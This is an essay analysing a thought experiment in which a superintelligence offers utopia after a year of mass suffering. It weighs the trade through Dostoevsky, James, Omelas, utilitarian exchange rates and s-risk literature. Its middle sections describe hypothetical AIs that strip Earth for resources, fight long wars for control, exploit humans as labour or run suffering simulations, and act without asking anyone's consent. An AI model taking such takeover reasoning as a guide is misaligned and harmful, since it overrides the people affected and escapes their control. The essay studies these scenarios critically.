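# A superintelligence that offers utopia after a period of mass suffering, and how to judge the trade

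## The offer and the terms that define it

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly every task. Suppose one could build a lasting utopia, but only through a period in which many people suffer terribly. The offer is that people can have both the suffering and the utopia, or neither. The transition is the period of severe harm between accepting the offer and the start of the utopia.

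The offer is a thought experiment about whether happiness can make up for suffering. No AI has made such an offer, and perhaps none ever will, but writers were arguing over similar bargains long before computers existed.

### Older versions of the bargain

The best-known version comes from Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880). In the chapter *Rebellion*, Ivan Karamazov, who collects reports of cruelty from newspapers and books, talks to his brother Alyosha, a novice monk. Ivan describes a girl of five whose parents beat her and shut her in a freezing privy all night, and a boy of eight who hurt a general's dog with a stone. The general had his hounds tear the boy to pieces. Ivan accepts that all this may end in a final harmony, in which everyone understands what the suffering was for, and he thinks he might even join in the praise. But he refuses the harmony in advance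 because he cannot see why children should suffer for it, and says that he is giving back his entrance ticket.

Ivan then asks whether Alyosha would agree to design human destiny so that people were happy in the end, if the design required torturing one small child to death. "No, I wouldn't consent," Alyosha says. Ivan also asks whether the people themselves could agree to accept happiness on those terms and stay happy forever. Alyosha can't believe they could.

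Eleven years later the American philosopher William James, in *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), imagined a world better than all the utopias of the social reformers. Millions would be permanently happy there on the condition that a "lost soul on the far-off edge of things" led a life of lonely torture. James used the case as part of his evidence for a psychological claim, that some moral feelings do not come from the habit of linking acts with pleasure and pain. We might feel an urge to clutch at the happiness, he wrote, and still feel at once how "hideous" it would be to enjoy it as the fruit of such a bargain. He described this reaction but did not argue that it is correct.

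Ursula K. Le Guin took the idea from James for her story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" (1973). She later said she had forgotten that Dostoevsky used it first. Omelas is a city of festivals and good harvests, without kings or soldiers. Its happiness depends on the misery of a single child, whom the citizens keep in filth and darkness. They learn of the child when they are old enough to understand. Most are horrified but come to accept it. A few walk out of the city alone and never come back.

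Readers who object to Omelas do so on different grounds, as Brian Tomasik, in *Omelas and Space Colonization*, points out. Some think it unfair that one child should suffer for everybody else, and would find it fair if each person suffered a little for his or her own greater joy. Others think that no paradise can outweigh abject misery, whoever has to endure it. The offer pulls these objections apart. If everyone goes through the transition and everyone reaches the utopia, the complaint about fairness loses much of its force, while the complaint about misery keeps all of it. (What the Omelas reaction implies about accepting a bargain on someone else's behalf is a further matter.)

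The AI version also differs from its forerunners in how long the suffering lasts, how many people suffer, and in being an actual proposal. The child in Omelas and James's lost soul suffer for as long as the others are happy, and Ivan's child dies. The AI transition ends, and people who went through it may be alive to enjoy what follows. The suffering may fall on all of humanity, in which case nobody is a scapegoat, but the total is billions of times greater. Ivan can stipulate to Alyosha that the torture is "essential and inevitable", because it is his example. A superintelligence would be telling people the same thing about its own plan, and it would understand far better than they did whether it was true.

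### What the answer depends on

Two offers can both promise utopia after suffering and deserve opposite answers. Six terms make the difference.

The terms include *how intense the suffering is and how long it lasts*. A year of torture is worse than a year of hunger and cold. Length matters too, although it is far from obvious that ten years of agony are exactly ten times as bad as one.

The suffering could fall on one person, a minority, everyone now alive, or beings who do not yet exist. The sufferers may also include animals, and digital minds if such minds can suffer.

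One term of the offer is who enjoys the utopia. This matters a great deal to Ivan, who says in *Rebellion* that he has not suffered just to "manure the soil of the future harmony for somebody else", and that he wants to be there when it arrives. *The astronomical sacrifice dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case in which the people who suffer are not the ones who benefit. A superintelligence does exactly what its makers asked, which is to create as much human value as possible, and so it neglects the people then living on Earth in order to settle space sooner.

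If people refuse the offer, life might go on much as before, or they might lose something by refusing. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes what people already alive could gain if superintelligence went well, such as ailing joints and clogged arteries restored to youthful condition, help in avoiding wars, and defences against new bioweapons. Refusing the offer may mean giving up these benefits, but there may be another way to get them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book argues that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, write on the book's website, in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, that there are many ways to pursue such benefits without gambling everyone's life. If a gentler route leads to the same utopia, refusal only delays it.

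*How certain the result is.* The suffering comes first. People would pay in full before they found out whether the utopia was real.

One term of the offer is who decides whether to accept it. Each person might choose individually, or a majority, a government or the AI might choose for everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares complain that in the real case of building superintelligence, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to endanger their families for the chance of a cure, or asked their families.

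### The base case

The base case assumes that all 8 billion people now alive suffer extremely for one year, and that each of them then lives 1,000 very happy years. It sets the value of refusing the offer at zero.

A person-year is one year of one person's experience. The transition contains 8 billion person-years of extreme suffering, and the utopia contains 8 trillion person-years of happiness (8 billion people × 1,000 years). The ratio of suffering to happiness is therefore 1 to 1,000, both for humanity as a whole and for each person. In an eighty-year life, the same proportion would be about 29 days of extreme suffering.

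| Term | Ivan's question | James | Omelas | Base case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering | Torture ending in death | A life of lonely torture | Lasting misery in filth and darkness | Extreme suffering for one year |
| Who bears it | One child | One "lost soul" | One child | All 8 billion people |
| Who enjoys the result | Humanity | Millions of others | The rest of the city | The same 8 billion people |
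| On refusal | Not stated | Not stated | The city loses its happiness | Counts as zero |
| Certainty | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Who decides | The architect | Those who would enjoy it | Each citizen, who stays or leaves | Left open |

Setting the value of refusal at zero is a simplification, not a claim that ordinary life is worthless. At this scale it is fairly mild. If 8 billion people had an average of forty ordinary years left, refusal would preserve 320 billion person-years, which is 4 percent of the number in the utopia. The simplification would be much worse if refusal led to its own catastrophe, or to a slower utopia without the suffering.

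Other simplifications are easier to miss. Everyone survives the transition without lasting harm. The year is equally bad for a child of three and an adult of forty. No animals suffer, the utopia adds no new people, and the AI keeps its word. The totals are the same whether 8 billion people volunteered or one official signed for all of them. The sections that follow change one assumption at a time.

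Whether the outcome is good overall depends on both the ratio of suffering to happiness in the future, which is 1 to 1,000 in the base case, and a person's exchange rate, the number of happy years they think it takes to outweigh one year of the suffering in question. Tobias Baumann (2017) draws this distinction in *S-risk FAQ* and credits it to David Althaus. Someone whose exchange rate is 100 will think the outcome good, and someone whose exchange rate is 10,000 will think it terrible, even if they agree on all the facts.

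### The moral concepts involved

Total utilitarianism is the view that we should bring about the greatest sum of well-being, counting everyone equally. In its classical form, well-being is happiness minus suffering. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, explain that a classical utilitarian weighs happiness and suffering symmetrically, so 10²⁰ happy lives are as good as 10²⁰ miserable lives are bad. They add that someone with this view might accept even astronomical numbers of suffering individuals if that were unavoidable in creating still larger numbers of happy ones. For a total utilitarian, accepting the offer in the base case is right if a year of extreme suffering is less than 1,000 times as bad as a very happy year is good.

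A constraint on harming is a moral rule against doing certain things to people even when this would produce more good overall. Theories of rights contain such rules. Sotala and Gloor give the example of a right to meaningful autonomy, which someone could violate by subjecting a mind to enormous, inescapable suffering. Someone who accepts constraints can agree that the base case ends well and still say that nobody may bring it about. Alyosha's answer to Ivan fits this position, because he refuses to be the architect but does not say that the building would make the world worse.

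Extreme suffering is suffering so intense that the person would give almost anything to make it stop. This is a stricter standard than "worse than death", which people apply quite widely. Sotala and Gloor cite a study of severely ill hospital patients, most of whom judged incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed to be worse than dying. The patients were mostly judging conditions they imagined. A person can also find such a condition worse than death without being in agony at every moment, whereas the base case supposes a year of agony.

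An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Sotala and Gloor count an outcome as astronomical suffering if, "at some point in time", enough beings are in hellish conditions that their suffering overwhelms all the suffering in Earth's history. A catastrophe can therefore qualify even if utopia follows. They keep a separate category for futures in which miserable lives outnumber happy ones among all the people who will ever live, and the base case clearly does not belong there.

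It is unclear whether the base case involves enough suffering to count as an s-risk. About 100 billion humans have ever lived, according to *The astronomical sacrifice dilemma*. If they went through an average of 29 days of extreme suffering each, their total would equal the 8 billion person-years of the transition. If the average is closer to one day, the transition would be about 29 times as large as the human total. Nobody knows the true average. Including animals makes the past total much larger. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, reports that meat production has killed at least 10 billion land animals a year since 1970, and about 70 billion a year by 2020, so the toll for those fifty years is at least 500 billion. Anyone who gives their suffering much weight will probably find that the base case, dreadful as it is, does not vastly exceed all earlier suffering.

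A shorter transition could easily pass the test if it involved more minds. Sotala and Gloor quote an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. One second of extreme suffering for that many minds would total about 3 × 10¹⁷ person-years, about 40 million times the base case.

Other definitions give different answers. Baumann also reports one that compares the suffering with the amount we should expect in the future. On that definition, the base case might qualify if humanity stayed on Earth, but would be negligible if a large and partly miserable civilisation were likely to spread through the galaxy. DiGiovanni speaks of intense involuntary suffering among large numbers of future beings. Eight billion people is a large number, but their suffering would not count if they had all freely chosen the transition. 80,000 Hours' *'S-risks'* notes that people often use "s-risk" to mean an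 outcome worse than human extinction. Anyone rejecting the offer as an s-risk in that sense would first have to show that the suffering outweighs the thousand years.

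## Why an AI that means well might cause a terrible transition

The base case assumes that people must go through a year of extreme suffering before they reach the utopia, but it doesn't explain why. Cruelty would be a simple explanation. It is harder to explain why an AI that means well, and is trying to bring about a future its makers would approve of, would put 8 billion people through a year of agony. It might be in a hurry, want the Earth for material, have to fight for control, or create minds that suffer while it works.

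### Haste

Nick Bostrom's paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many people the starlight now going unused could support if humanity had already settled the local supercluster of galaxies. Each second of delay wastes enough energy for up to 10²⁹ human lives simulated on computers. For biological humans the figure is 10¹⁴, which Sotala and Gloor also cite.

An AI can share our goals and still have a reason to disregard everyone now alive. The AI in the LessWrong post on the astronomical sacrifice dilemma starts with limited resources, and any it uses to keep people fed and housed can't go toward reaching other stars. By Bostrom's estimate, the lives it could create by leaving sooner vastly outnumber the lives on Earth. So it takes over the farmland and power stations, lets the people who depended on them go without, and launches as early as it can. The post does not claim that this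 would be right, and remarks on the "abhorrent feeling" of the conclusion.

If each second of delay loses 10²⁹ potential lives, then a delay of 8 × 10⁻²⁰ seconds loses eight billion, as many as there are people on Earth. That is a little under a tenth of an attosecond (an attosecond is a billionth of a billionth of a second). If we count only biological humans, the equivalent delay is 80 microseconds, which is still too short to ask anyone for permission.

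The base case gives a similar result. Suppose the AI thinks that a year of extreme suffering is as bad as 1,000 happy years are good. The transition is then as bad as 8 trillion happy years, or 100 billion lives of eighty years each, are good. The AI would put everyone through it to save a little more than one attosecond at the digital rate, or one millisecond at the biological rate.

But this argument does not really lead to the base case. The lives that justify haste belong to people who would otherwise never exist, and an AI that reasons this way has no obvious motive to give the sufferers their thousand years. (It might also ask for another sacrifice as soon as it found something bigger to aim at.)

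Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, measured a different loss from delaying space settlement, the galaxies that the expansion of space carries beyond our reach. About 20 billion are still reachable, and roughly three, or one part in 5 billion of the total, become unreachable each year. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02 percent out of reach, and waiting 100 million years about 2 percent. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, rejects a "grand strategy of haste" for this reason. He argues that a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the chance of success, or the quality of what people go on to build, by more than one part in 5 billion. Bostrom concluded much the same from his own figures, arguing that a utilitarian should care more about whether humanity ever settles space than about how soon.

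The dilemma remains, because an AI that gained nothing by waiting a year would still lose three galaxies, which could hold far more people than Earth does. But if there is more than a 1 in 5 billion chance that another year of checking would catch a mistake that ruins the whole plan, the AI should wait. An AI about to let everyone alive suffer because of a moral theory should probably put the chance of a mistake higher than that.

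### Earth as raw material

Nate Soares's LessWrong post *But why would the AI kill us?* explains that an AI indifferent to people could burn them, and other living things, for the energy they store. Even if it left them alone, it would want the Sun's energy, and Earth would freeze if it surrounded the Sun with collectors to capture all the light (a Dyson sphere). A benevolent AI has the same uses for the energy. Its concern for people gives it a reason to hold back, but that reason counts for very little in the calculation that favors haste.

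Most versions of this story end in mass death rather than a long period of suffering followed by utopia. If an AI takes the planet apart in an afternoon, nobody survives to enjoy a utopia, so the transition on offer requires something slower. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to Soares in the comments, thinks a ruined climate is more plausible than a Dyson sphere, because an AI that builds industry as fast as it can will wreck the human habitat as a by-product. Harvests might fail while the factories spread, and an AI that had always meant to come back for the survivors might do so only once it had finished building, which would be fairly close to the transition in the offer.

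Earth is not especially good material, however, and an AI that stripped it would do so because it was the closest. In *The far future of intelligent life*, a talk on settling the universe, Stuart Armstrong proposes making solar collectors out of Mercury. Half that planet's mass would make a shell about half a millimetre thick, which is plenty for mirrors. *Eternity in six hours*, by Armstrong and Sandberg, concludes that a civilisation with the resources of a whole star could quite easily launch a settlement of the entire reachable universe. The blog post *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) starts from this result and adds that self-copying probes would not need much energy.

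### A long fight

An AI may have to win control before it can build a utopia. A LessWrong post of March 2026, *Less capable misaligned ASIs imply more suffering*, argues that a weaker misaligned superintelligence would cause more suffering than a stronger one. A very strong AI that turned on humanity might win within hours or days. One that was only just strong enough to win would use cruder methods and take much longer, and most of the suffering would happen during that time.

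A weaker AI would also need people. Humans keep animals in factory farms because they cannot yet make meat and leather as cheaply any other way. An AI that could not yet build everything from scratch might similarly use humans as labour or as subjects for studying human behaviour. The worst case is therefore an AI of intermediate ability that can overpower humanity, but only slowly, and still needs people.

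The post is about misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, and it considers only cases in which the AI wins. (The post concedes that if a weak AI attacked and failed, the scare might lead people to prevent later attacks.) But a benevolent AI might also end up in a long war, because governments and companies with their own AIs might resist it. If it thought the utopia was worth a war and could not win quickly, the war might easily last a year.

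In his reply to Soares, Christiano considers conflict the most likely reason for an AI to harm people. Rival AIs might seize the resources people need to survive, because a lead of a few days could decide which AI gets most of the universe. A weak AI might also threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats. Soares thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage fairly easily, so he does not expect long fights. If he is right, conflict is a poor explanation for a year-long transition.

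A third LessWrong post, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, also places the danger of catastrophic harm in the period before AIs have an overwhelming advantage, because after that they get nothing useful out of people and have no practical reason to mistreat them. The post raises the possibility that the first human-level AIs would refuse, perhaps for decades, to build superintelligence until they knew how to do it safely. A benevolent AI could similarly avoid most of a war by waiting until it could win without one, but it cannot make its rivals wait.

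### Minds that suffer while the AI works

The victims could include beings that the AI creates. Sotala and Gloor suggest that evolution may have arrived at pain because it was the simplest way to guide behaviour. An AI that builds robots or software agents to work for it might give them pain for the same reason. In one of their examples, a classical utilitarian AI that took the figure of 10¹⁴ lives a second literally might build space-settling robots that suffer, because it would take longer to design ones that don't.

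An AI might also simulate people in enough detail that the simulations were conscious, use them to study psychology and society, and then delete them. Bostrom calls this mind crime. Sotala and Gloor mostly blame AIs that are indifferent to suffering or that care only about humans, but a careful and kind AI would have a motive too. Before it put 8 billion real people through a transition, it would want to know how they would cope, and the most accurate way to find out might be to simulate the whole transition. One simulation would double the suffering in the base case. A thousand would add 8 trillion person-years of suffering, as many as there are happy years in the utopia, and raise the ratio of suffering to happiness from 1 to 1,000 to about 1 to 1.

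Nobody knows whether such simulations would feel anything. If very simple programs can suffer, an AI could create enormous numbers of sufferers without noticing or caring. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, there may be few. Sotala and Gloor also mention David Pearce's idea of minds that run on "gradients of bliss", guided by differences between more and less pleasure. If such minds can do the work, an AI would build workers that suffer only because it was easier. Suffering is harder to avoid in rehearsals, because a faithful simulation of a person in agony may have to be in agony itself. The AI could then prevent the suffering only by accepting a less accurate prediction.

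### What it would cost to spare people

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined an AI that maximises pleasure by turning all the matter it can reach into hedonium, the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure. Everyone would die, because human brains are nothing like hedonium. He suggested leaving people a small reserve, "say the Milky Way", and converting the other hundred billion galaxies. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström calls this an "astonishing compromise" between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

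Sparing the Earth would mean giving up far less than a galaxy. Earth catches about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's light, and the reachable universe contains at least 10²¹ stars. If the Sun is an average star, Earth receives at most about 5 × 10⁻³¹ of the starlight in the reachable universe.

| What people keep | Share of the reachable universe given up |
|---|---|
| The sunlight that now falls on Earth | 1 part in 2 × 10³⁰ |
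| The whole solar system | 1 part in 10²¹ |
| One month before the AI sets out | 1 part in 60 billion |
| The Milky Way | 1 part in 20 billion |
| One year before the AI sets out | 1 part in 5 billion |

The figure of a month comes from Christiano, who guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI down by "more like a month than a year". By comparison, an AI would lose no more by giving up the solar system for ever than by waiting about a sixth of a millisecond. A hurried AI therefore has a far stronger motive to use the Earth in its first weeks than to keep it afterwards.

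Bostrom wrote that the universe with the reserve would be nearly as good "in fractional terms". The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticized this phrase in an earlier blog post, *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014). He thinks the other galaxies are irrelevant to the decision because they turn out the same either way. The choice affects only the Milky Way, where, in his made-up numbers, the reserve would let 10²⁴ beings thrive instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. He suggests that excusing this because the rest of the universe is doing well may be like excusing a murder because 7 billion other people are still alive. Häggström says he would be inclined to choose the reserve himself, but he denies that someone who chooses it while believing that morality requires maximizing pleasure is giving morality much weight.

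His objection applies to the Earth as well. On the estimate that one star could support 10²⁵ minds, the sunlight that falls on Earth could power about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ of them, more than half a million for each person alive. An AI that only maximises the total will take that sunlight, however large the numbers in the table are.

The small fractions matter more to an AI that is unsure of its values or cares about more than one thing. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Bostrom compare three options: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds that get far more well-being from the same resources, and giving humans 0.01 percent and the digital minds the rest. They judge the third option about 99.99 percent as good as the best one for a total utilitarian, and perhaps 90 percent or more as good as the best one for ordinary humans. By Ord's count, 0.01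 percent is 2 million galaxies. Shulman and Bostrom recommend the split partly as a hedge against moral error. An AI can value that hedge without thinking that galaxies elsewhere excuse what it does here.

An AI might not have to care much about people to spare them. Christiano points out that people would happily spend more than a trillionth of their resources, about $100 a year for all of humanity, on things like preserving the environment or respecting gods they doubt exist. A commenter on *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counters that leaving Earth its small share of sunlight might matter as little to an AI as a couple of dollars does to a billionaire, and billionaires don't give everyone a couple of dollars. This is a good reason to worry about AIs in general, but a weaker reason to worry about one that means well, because such an AI would use a trillionth of its resources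 to save 8 billion people from agony.

### Anaesthesia, sleep and waiting

Even if the AI needs the Earth for a year, that doesn't explain why anybody has to be awake. An AI that can build a lasting utopia can presumably keep people unconscious and wake them when it has finished.

The cost is not prohibitive even for a strict maximiser. The Sun gives out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so if it powered 10²⁵ digital minds, each would run on 40 watts. A resting human body uses about 100. Suppose that feeding and looking after a sleeper took a hundred times as much power as the body itself. The AI would then give up 250 happy digital years to spare one person a year of extreme suffering. If it thinks such a year as bad as 1,000 happy years are good, that is a bargain. (It might prefer to kill people painlessly, which is cheaper still, but then it is no longer offering them a utopia.)

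The calculation changes if sedating people delays the launch. It might well do so in the first days, when every machine is needed to make more machines, and a strict maximiser would object to any delay longer than an attosecond. This is about the only kind of AI for which leaving people awake makes sense, and it would be very odd to describe it as meaning well.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests, in its comments, a method that needs fewer resources, which is to scan everyone, store the data, and run or rebuild the people later. An even more frugal AI could skip the scans and restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives, which would preserve the species but kill everyone now alive. Another commenter, discussing frozen brains, doubts that a reconstruction would be the same person and thinks it would be more like a twin. Sleep avoids this doubt because the original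 brain survives.

The AI could also wait. By Ord's figures, a century's delay would lose one part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies, and the AI could use that time to mine Mercury, design robots that feel no pain, and persuade people instead of fighting them. But about 60 million people die each year, and in the base case each of them would miss 1,000 happy years, so every year of delay would lose 60 billion happy years. If a year of extreme suffering is as bad as 100 happy years are good, avoiding the transition would justify a delay of up to about 13 years. If it is as bad as 1,000, the limit rises to about 130 years. An AI that could preserve the dying until the utopia was ready would not face this choice.

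An AI might also withhold anaesthesia for a less rational reason. Sotala and Gloor recall that some people in Victorian London opposed its use in childbirth because it might give women "improper" dreams, which they thought more important to prevent than the pain. An AI that learned its values from humans might get nearly all of them right but also pick up one like this, and it would then cause needless suffering while sincerely meaning well.

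### Unavoidable, or only cheaper?

Any AI needs matter and energy and cannot travel faster than light, and galaxies will keep drifting out of reach while it prepares. None of these physical limits requires anyone to suffer. An AI might ruin the Earth to leave sooner, or build workers that suffer, probably because designing ones that don't would take longer. The time saved may matter a great deal to a total utilitarian, but people who hear that the suffering is "necessary" should ask what it is necessary for, because a utopia doesn't need every galaxy or an early start.

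A well-meaning AI may be unable to avoid some harms. If a hostile AI is about to take over, waiting may be worse than fighting, and a war against an equal opponent would leave the well-meaning AI few resources for putting 8 billion people safely to sleep. It then can't prevent their suffering, even though a stronger AI could have. The utopia might also depend on people having suffered, as some kinds of wisdom or solidarity might. We can't settle that with physics, but it would be strange if the right amount of suffering were a year of agony for everyone, including three-year-olds.

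The claim that a terrible transition is necessary is most believable from a weak AI, but a weak AI is in a poor position to guarantee utopia. Keeping people unconscious for a year looks much easier than keeping them very happy for a thousand. An AI could consistently claim that the suffering is necessary and that utopia will follow only if it is weak during the transition and expects to become far stronger afterwards. People would then suffer for a utopia that depends on abilities the AI does not yet have. An AI that already had those abilities and still asked for the suffering would be choosing it, which is a reason to doubt its other promises.

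## Weighing a period of suffering against a long happy future

Suppose someone thinks that enough happiness would outweigh a year of extreme suffering, and can put a rough number on it. (Some people think no amount would be enough, and their reasons come later.) The outcome of the offer is then better than refusal if

happy person-years gained > exchange rate × person-years of suffering.

The break-even rate is the number of happy person-years gained, compared with refusing, divided by the number of person-years of suffering. In the base case, it is 8 trillion ÷ 8 billion, or 1,000. A total utilitarian should accept if their exchange rate is lower than that.

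David Althaus, who proposed distinguishing the two ratios, calls a person's exchange rate their N-ratio (for "normative") and the ratio of good to bad they expect in the future their E-ratio (for "expected"). He speaks of bads and goods because most people care about more than suffering and happiness, such as injustice, love and knowledge. The further a person's E-ratio exceeds their N-ratio, the better they should expect the future to be.

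When two people disagree about the offer, it helps to know which ratio they disagree about. Evidence about the AI's plan can change an E-ratio, and doubts about its promise will lower it, but neither has much bearing on how bad a year of agony is.

### Changing the terms

Each row of this table changes one thing about the base case, except that the third adds deaths to the delay in the second.

| Change to the base case | Break-even rate |
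|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| Refusal delays the utopia by 50 years, and everyone lives to see it | 50 |
| The same delay, but 3 billion people die while they wait | about 400 |
| Happy years count 1 percent less for each year of waiting | about 100 |
| Each person's happiness has a ceiling worth 200 happy years | about 200 |
| The utopia adds 10²⁵ happy new minds, who count in full | about 10¹⁸ |

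The calculation for a 50-year delay assumes that the utopia ends on the same date whatever people decide, so each survivor loses 50 happy years if it starts late. If everybody gets a full 1,000 years whenever it starts, the survivors gain nothing by accepting and should refuse at any exchange rate above zero. The people who die waiting, about 3 billion at the present death rate, each lose the whole 1,000 years. With a fixed end date, the average gain from accepting is (3 billion × 1,000 + 5 billion × 50) ÷ 8 billion, or about 406 years per person, and more than nine-tenths of the total gain goes to people who would otherwise have died.

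Pure time discounting means counting a benefit for less only because it comes later, and not because it is less likely to come. At 1 percent a year, a thousand happy years that start next year are worth

1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … + 1/1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 100

happy years now. Letting the utopia run forever would add less than two days to this. The result depends heavily on the rate: at 0.1 percent a year the thousand years count as about 632, and at 3 percent as about 33.

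Discounting makes the offer look worse only because the suffering comes first. If the AI put the year of agony after the thousand happy years, a person who discounts at 1 percent would count it as about 25 minutes of agony today, and should accept at any exchange rate up to about 2 million. Yet the agony would be just as bad when it arrived. People may well care less about their own distant future, but that seems a poor reason to think agony in the year 3000 is hardly bad.

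### A ceiling on how good a future can be

The rule assumes that the thousandth happy year adds as much value as the first. An essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill in *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025) gives a reason to doubt this. If value keeps rising in proportion to resources, then a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future spread across the galaxies, with extinction otherwise, is much better than a guaranteed utopia around one star. Many people find that conclusion fanatical. One way to avoid it is to suppose that value is bounded, so that each addition to an already good future counts for less and the total never passes some limit.

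Suppose *n* happy years are worth 200 × (1 − e^(−n/200)) to a person. The first few years count almost in full, but a thousand years are worth about 199 and a million are worth about 200. Extending the utopia from a thousand years to a million would then hardly improve the AI's offer.

The ceiling lowers the break-even rate only if it applies to happiness alone. If it applies instead to what is left after subtracting the suffering from the happiness, the break-even rate stays at 1,000, because a ceiling can shrink a positive number but can't turn it negative.

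Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is more natural to treat goods and bads separately, but they show that this can have extreme results. Suppose a good society around one star achieves more than half of the maximum possible value from goods, and that the disvalue of bads has an equal limit. Then a civilisation that fills all 10²² reachable stars and uses one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things contains a star system's worth of bads, and so loses more than half of the value it could have had.

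Adding goods and bads together before applying a limit has an odd result too. A future with a million galaxies of misery, and just enough happy galaxies to cancel them out, would go from worthless to excellent if somebody added one pleasant solar system. A limit on how much bads can count is also hard to defend. If the transition had already brought the world close to that limit, an AI could make the transition a century longer and, on this view, the outcome would be almost no worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the least implausible kind of bounded view limits goods separately and sets no meaningful limit on bads. Anyone who agrees should be suspicious of an AI that asks for a longer transition and offers a bigger utopia in return.

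### What sets the exchange rate

An exchange rate between suffering and happiness applies only to particular kinds of each. Althaus imagines a woman, Anna, who would accept one minute of torture only in return for many years of a flourishing life, but would accept a week of depression for a single hour of the same life. If we had asked her only about torture, we might have concluded that she gives suffering enormous weight in general.

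The exchange rate depends on how intense the suffering and the happiness are, and on whether suffering gets extra weight when the two are equally intense. Suppose a year in the transition is 100 times as far below neutral as a year in the utopia is above it. Someone who gives suffering no extra weight will then have an exchange rate of 100. In draft work on moral uncertainty, MacAskill estimates that bads like suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as goods like happiness. Multiplying this by the difference in intensity gives an exchange rate of about 400 to 1,000, and at 1,000 the base case only breaks even.

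The worst pains people know are probably further from neutral than the best pleasures. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, describes "necklacing", a practice from 1980s South Africa in which attackers put a petrol-filled tyre around a victim and set it alight. Death could take 20 minutes. He thinks most of us would not accept torture in exchange for any emotional experience of the same length. He credits Carl Shulman with an evolutionary explanation: an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce in a moment, but in a moment it can gain at most a chance at one pregnancy, or some status that may help it find mates later.

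An AI that builds a utopia does not have to keep this imbalance. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy and wrote that one might give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss it gave him. If "a few" means five, each second of that bliss was worth about 60 million seconds of ordinary life. They suspect he was exaggerating, but a far smaller improvement would still matter.

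If the AI could make people ten times as happy as the base case assumes, an exchange rate of 100 would fall to 10. People would go through the transition with ordinary brains, so their suffering would be no worse than in the base case.

A longer period of suffering can instead raise the exchange rate. Suppose 100 happy days would outweigh one day of extreme suffering, but each further day is 1 percent worse than the day before, as exhaustion and despair set in. Over a year, the average day is about ten times as bad as the first, so the exchange rate for the whole year is about 1,008 happy days per day of suffering. Someone who would have accepted a single day on these terms should therefore refuse the base case. If people got used to the suffering, the rate would fall, though suffering that people can get used to may not be extreme in the sense used here.

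### The case for equal weight

The classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and Henry Sidgwick thought a pain is exactly as bad as an equally intense pleasure is good. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, calls this the most common view among hedonists, who think only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself.

In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues against friends who call themselves negative utilitarians, meaning that they give happiness less weight than suffering, or none. He asks what it could mean to say that one unit of suffering matters more than one unit of happiness, since neither has a natural unit. If we define the units by how much they matter morally, a unit of each matters equally by definition.

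Benthamite, who posts videos about ethics, answers that we could use matter as the common measure. We would use a fixed number of particles to build the happiest possible brain, and the same number to build the brain that suffers most. This gives "one unit" a meaning, but a defender of equal weight could say that the second brain is further from neutral than the first. Woodard mentions a more practical method in *The Value and Significance of Ill-Being*. Some psychologists think people can match the intensity of different sensations, such as the loudness of a sound and the sweetness of a taste, and people might match pleasures with pains in the same way.

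Ord's main argument is that giving suffering extra weight can make everyone worse off. Suppose everybody wants to accept 5 units of suffering for 10 units of happiness, both measured by their effect on that person's well-being. Someone who gives suffering triple weight has to call this a bad trade, although it benefits every person it affects. The same can happen in the base case. If the year of agony reduces each person's well-being by as much as 500 happy years would add, everyone still gains the equivalent of 500 happy years overall, but triple weight turns that gain into a loss of 500.

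This argument works only if the extra weight comes in after we have measured each person's well-being. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, argues that pain is already worse for the person who feels it than an equally intense pleasure is good for them. On this view, if the pain of stubbing a toe is as intense as the pleasure of hearing a favourite song, someone who experiences both is slightly worse off overall. *Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being* proposes that this is because pain drives us to pursue certain ends while distracting us from pursuing them. On views like these, accepting pain in exchange for equally intense pleasure may be bad for everyone who does it, and what is good for each person does not conflict with what is good overall.

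Ord also discusses a case very close to the offer, a utopia that can only be built by forcing innocent people to suffer. He agrees that something about it is abhorrent, but he doesn't think this shows that suffering has extra weight. He argues that the utopia would still seem tainted if it contained less suffering than the society it replaced, so the problem must be that people's suffering was used to build it. This explanation is probably right for many reactions to the offer, though Knutsson (2016) criticizes Ord's essay for making strong claims with too few caveats and for not pointing readers to published work that challenges them.

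### The case for extra weight

The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld asks us to imagine a drug with no drawbacks that gives joy as intense as the pain that anaesthesia prevents. It seems clear to him that supplying the drug would matter less than supplying the anaesthetic. Most people would probably agree, but they could have several reasons. Woodard, who discusses the example, points out that we may have a stronger duty to relieve suffering even if the suffering is no worse than the joy is good. The surgical patient is also worse off than the person who goes without the drug, and many people give priority to whoever is worse off.

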